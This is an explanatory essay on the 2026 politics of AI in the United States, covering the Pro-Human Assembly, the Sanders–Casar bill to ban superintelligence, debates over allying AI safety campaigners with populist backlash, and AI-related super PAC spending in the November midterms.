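On 15 September 2026, three days after Dario Amodei's essay, the Future of Life Institute held a "Pro-Human Assembly" in Washington. Sanders and Steve Bannon both spoke to nearly 300 people, according to WKAR's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon call for curbs on AI* (2026). The actor Ashley Judd, clergy from several denominations and parents of children who had died by suicide after talking to chatbots also took part.

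Sanders and Bannon gave similar accounts of the problem. Sanders said the public had almost no say in AI, and Bannon said technology leaders had money and power but not people's trust. Both were making the case for AI populism, and Bannon told the audience, "We're not doomers." But they disagreed about what to do. Sanders hoped that Trump and Chinese leader Xi Jinping would negotiate a treaty to pause advanced AI. Bannon wanted to remove all Chinese nationals from American laboratories and restrict the exchange of chips and knowledge with China. Either policy might slow development somewhere, but removing Chinese scientists from American laboratories would make a treaty with China harder to get.

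The assembly didn't produce a joint bill. The next day, Senator Elizabeth Warren backed a pause on advanced AI (Stan, 2026, *Hit the brakes*), and her Democratic colleague Chris Van Hollen asked Congress to "pump the brakes" (Common Dreams). Amodei's essay and Jacob Coxon's resignation were also in the news that week, so the assembly may have had little to do with either statement. Meanwhile, the House of Representatives was preparing to vote on a bill to protect households from data centres raising their electricity bills.

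On 23 September, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Their press release, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, describes these measures:

- a permanent ban on developing or releasing superintelligence
- a pause on advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence has safety rules and a way to review models
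- up to 20 years in prison for people who break the rules, and a "corporate death penalty" for companies
- a foreign policy aimed at preventing superintelligence in every country

The bill counts an AI as superintelligent if it "exceeds human cognitive performance and capabilities across most domains" or could destroy or disempower humanity. Either test would be hard to apply. Developers often discover what a model can do only after training it, and by then they might already have broken the law. The pause would reduce that risk by stopping the most advanced projects until officials had worked out how to check them.

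Several employees of AI companies endorsed Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar's bill to ban artificial superintelligence, including a Google DeepMind engineer who thought existential catastrophe was the most likely outcome of current AI development. But the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) gave the bill little chance in a Republican Congress that hadn't agreed even on much weaker rules. Casar wanted Democrats to make it a priority if they won the midterms, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. Dahlkamp and Brugger's *Bernie Sanders, Greg Casar call for ban on artificial superintelligence* (2026) reported that he had earlier urged Democrats to be "AI populists".

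### The case for using public anger

Safety campaigners who favour these alliances can point out that expert warnings alone achieved little. No laboratory paused because of the 2023 letter, and few people vote based on the risk of extinction. Far more people are angry about jobs, electricity or chatbots that harm children, and politicians have to listen to them.

In May 2023, the evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller predicted that people would come to see AI as evil, much as they see child abuse or chemical weapons, and that this could slow its development more than any regulation. In his account, the stigma would spread from AI researchers to everyone who dealt with them. Researchers would leave for more respectable work, investors would sell their shares, and suppliers would refuse to do business with AI companies. Governments would find it easier to pass laws against something that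 voters already considered immoral. He expected unemployment, sexual uses of AI and violence to provoke the backlash within 20 years.

He was right that a backlash would come, and it came early in that period. Job losses are one cause, as he expected. But data centres, which weren't among his main triggers, have moved more voters than any other issue. People object to them mostly as they might to a noisy factory, and most Americans who oppose one are far from thinking AI researchers are wicked.

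The stigma has also had few of the effects he predicted. Investors readily bought Anthropic's shares when the company went public. A few researchers have resigned, but far more employees have called for a slowdown while keeping their jobs. The best example of moral pressure is Greg Brockman of OpenAI cancelling a planned $25 million political donation to an industry campaign fund after many of the company's employees objected.

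Some people on the safety side want to share arguments as well as votes with AI's other critics. The 2026 forum review of Cory Doctorow's book argued that his account of workers who serve machines belongs in AI safety. The two groups would then share more than an opponent, but safety researchers would have to care about bad working conditions even when nobody's survival is at stake.

### Weak arguments, party politics and the wrong targets

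An alliance can damage safety campaigners' credibility. Suppose they tell a town that a data centre will drain its reservoir, and the company then shows that the data centre will use only 1% of the reservoir's water. People who feel misled may stop believing the campaigners about rogue AI too. Campaigners who call AI a useless machine for making bad pictures will also struggle to persuade the same audience that AI could take over the world, even if both claims are reasonable about different systems.

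There is little sign so far that weak arguments have made people trust safety campaigners less about extinction. Engagious found that a story moving from present harms to catastrophe worked with both liberals and conservatives, but the present harms in it were all fairly serious. A fairer test would show some people a false or exaggerated claim about water, correct it, and measure whether they trusted the same campaigner less about extinction.

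The danger of AI safety becoming a partisan issue is better documented. *AI scares and changing public beliefs*, a forum post written soon after Microsoft's Bing chatbot alarmed its users in early 2023, welcomed such scares as a chance to make people take the risk seriously. But it warned against repeating what happened with climate change, when half of the American public became more sceptical as the scientific evidence grew stronger. It attributed this to the social rewards people get for sharing their group's beliefs. Opinions about AI risk were weak at the time and didn't follow party lines, so the post urged campaigners to win people over with respect and modesty before that changed.

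By September 2026 a political split had begun to appear, with fear of extinction rising among liberals but not conservatives. Safety campaigners' alliances with left-wing critics may have contributed, along with Trump's attacks on the warnings. The Future of Life Institute has clearly tried to prevent such a split by recruiting Bannon and Beck. Their support hasn't been enough, though the gap might be wider without it.

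The allies may also win laws that don't reduce the risk, such as local limits on data centres. A company left with 10% less computing power than it had planned could still train its most advanced model at full speed and give its customers a slower chatbot. Limits strict enough to delay the most advanced models would have to cover far more than a few dozen towns, and other countries could still build data centres.

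Miotti wants to avoid this by banning only superintelligence. He considers AI in general vital for defence, science and the economy, and he thinks that merely slowing progress towards superintelligence would do nothing to prevent extinction. His plan better fits the danger he fears, but it offers little to the people who are angry now. A town would still get its data centre, and an illustrator would still lose commissions and might reasonably ask why she should campaign for the ban.

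### Campaign money and the November 2026 elections

Two rival networks of super PACs, which are American political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums, fought over AI in 2026. Public First wants stricter regulation and gets much of its money from Anthropic and Amodei. Leading the Future wants light national rules, and its main donors are Brockman and the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. The figures in the table come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, which appeared when two of Leading the Future's races were still undecided.

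| | Public First | Leading the Future |
|---|---|---|
| Total spending | Over $63 million | At least $54 million |
| Candidates elected to Congress | 10 of 17 | 41 of 48 |
| Spending on Alex Bores's primary | $15 million for him | $8 million against him |

Leading the Future won more often mainly because it supported many candidates in safe seats. In its most famous contest, it opposed Alex Bores, a New York legislator running for Congress. He had written the state's RAISE Act, which requires the largest developers to have safety plans and report serious incidents. Bores lost the Democratic primary in June. Public First spent almost twice as much to help him as Leading the Future spent to defeat him, so money alone can't explain the result, and voters may have preferred another Democrat. The defeat also mobilised safety campaigners and led to the staff protests that preceded Brockman's withdrawal.

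Both networks then mostly avoided competitive races. They put $50.7 million into primaries and only 5% of their direct spending into contested general elections, according to Sledge's totals, which HR NEWS (2026) reports in *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms*. In *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, Sledge (2026) attributed the industry's change of tactics to opposition from voters in both parties.

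Chow (2026) reports in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that Democrats won control of Congress in November and that anger over data centres helped shape important races. Gina Hinojosa in Texas and Sherrod Brown in Ohio used the issue in successful campaigns against Republican incumbents. The industry's clearest defeat was in South Carolina, where its allies spent $4.8 million in the final weeks on Senator Darline Graham. She lost to Annie Andrews, who campaigned for better protection of children online (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026, *Dems made Big Tech a foil*).

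It is harder to say how many votes AI changed. In one exit poll, reported in the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*, 56% of voters called AI and data centres crucial or a major factor in their decision. But people can call an issue a major factor just because a pollster mentions it, and other polls found that the economy mattered more. Democrats also did very well generally that year. If the party gained six points across a state, a candidate who campaigned against data centres and gained six points got no extra votes from the issue. To measure the effect, we would need to compare such candidates with similar Democrats who hardly mentioned data centres.

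The results were better for safety campaigners than those totals suggest. Wiener won a seat in the House of Representatives, as did Manny Rutinel, who helped to write Colorado's AI law. Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia, who was easily re-elected, complained in his victory speech that technology bosses were building bunkers while warning that their own AI could cause extinction. That complaint could have appealed to both populists and safety campaigners.

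Campaign spending could still divide these allies. In North Carolina, a Public First committee spent more than $1.6 million to help Representative Valerie Foushee defeat a progressive challenger, Nida Allam. Public First's backers want to regulate AI but are enthusiastic about the technology, unlike many of its opponents on the left. Guardrails Alliance, a group closer to the backlash, spent over $1 million against the California Democrat Jimmy Gomez, who lost to a challenger it supported, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*.

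The laws passed so far give limited support to the idea that public anger brings safety rules. California and New York adopted their rules for the largest developers in 2025, before most of the rise in opposition to data centres. The backlash of 2026 has mainly produced limits on data centres, including restrictions that 43 cities approved in November. The federal government still relies on voluntary measures. According to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Trump set up a process in June through which companies can choose to share new models with officials before release.

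Democratic anger won't be enough to change that soon. Most bills need 60 of the 100 votes in the Senate, and overriding a presidential veto takes two-thirds of both chambers, so any serious law before 2029 will need either Trump's signature or many Republican votes. Some Republicans may be persuadable. Byron Donalds, who was elected governor of Florida with over $2 million in support from Leading the Future, has backed state AI laws that the group's donors oppose. The Republican lobbyist Greta Joynes said her party's promise to beat China on AI had failed to win over voters. But several of the Republicans whom Public First supported lost their races, which leaves safety campaigners with fewer allies in the party they most need to persuade.
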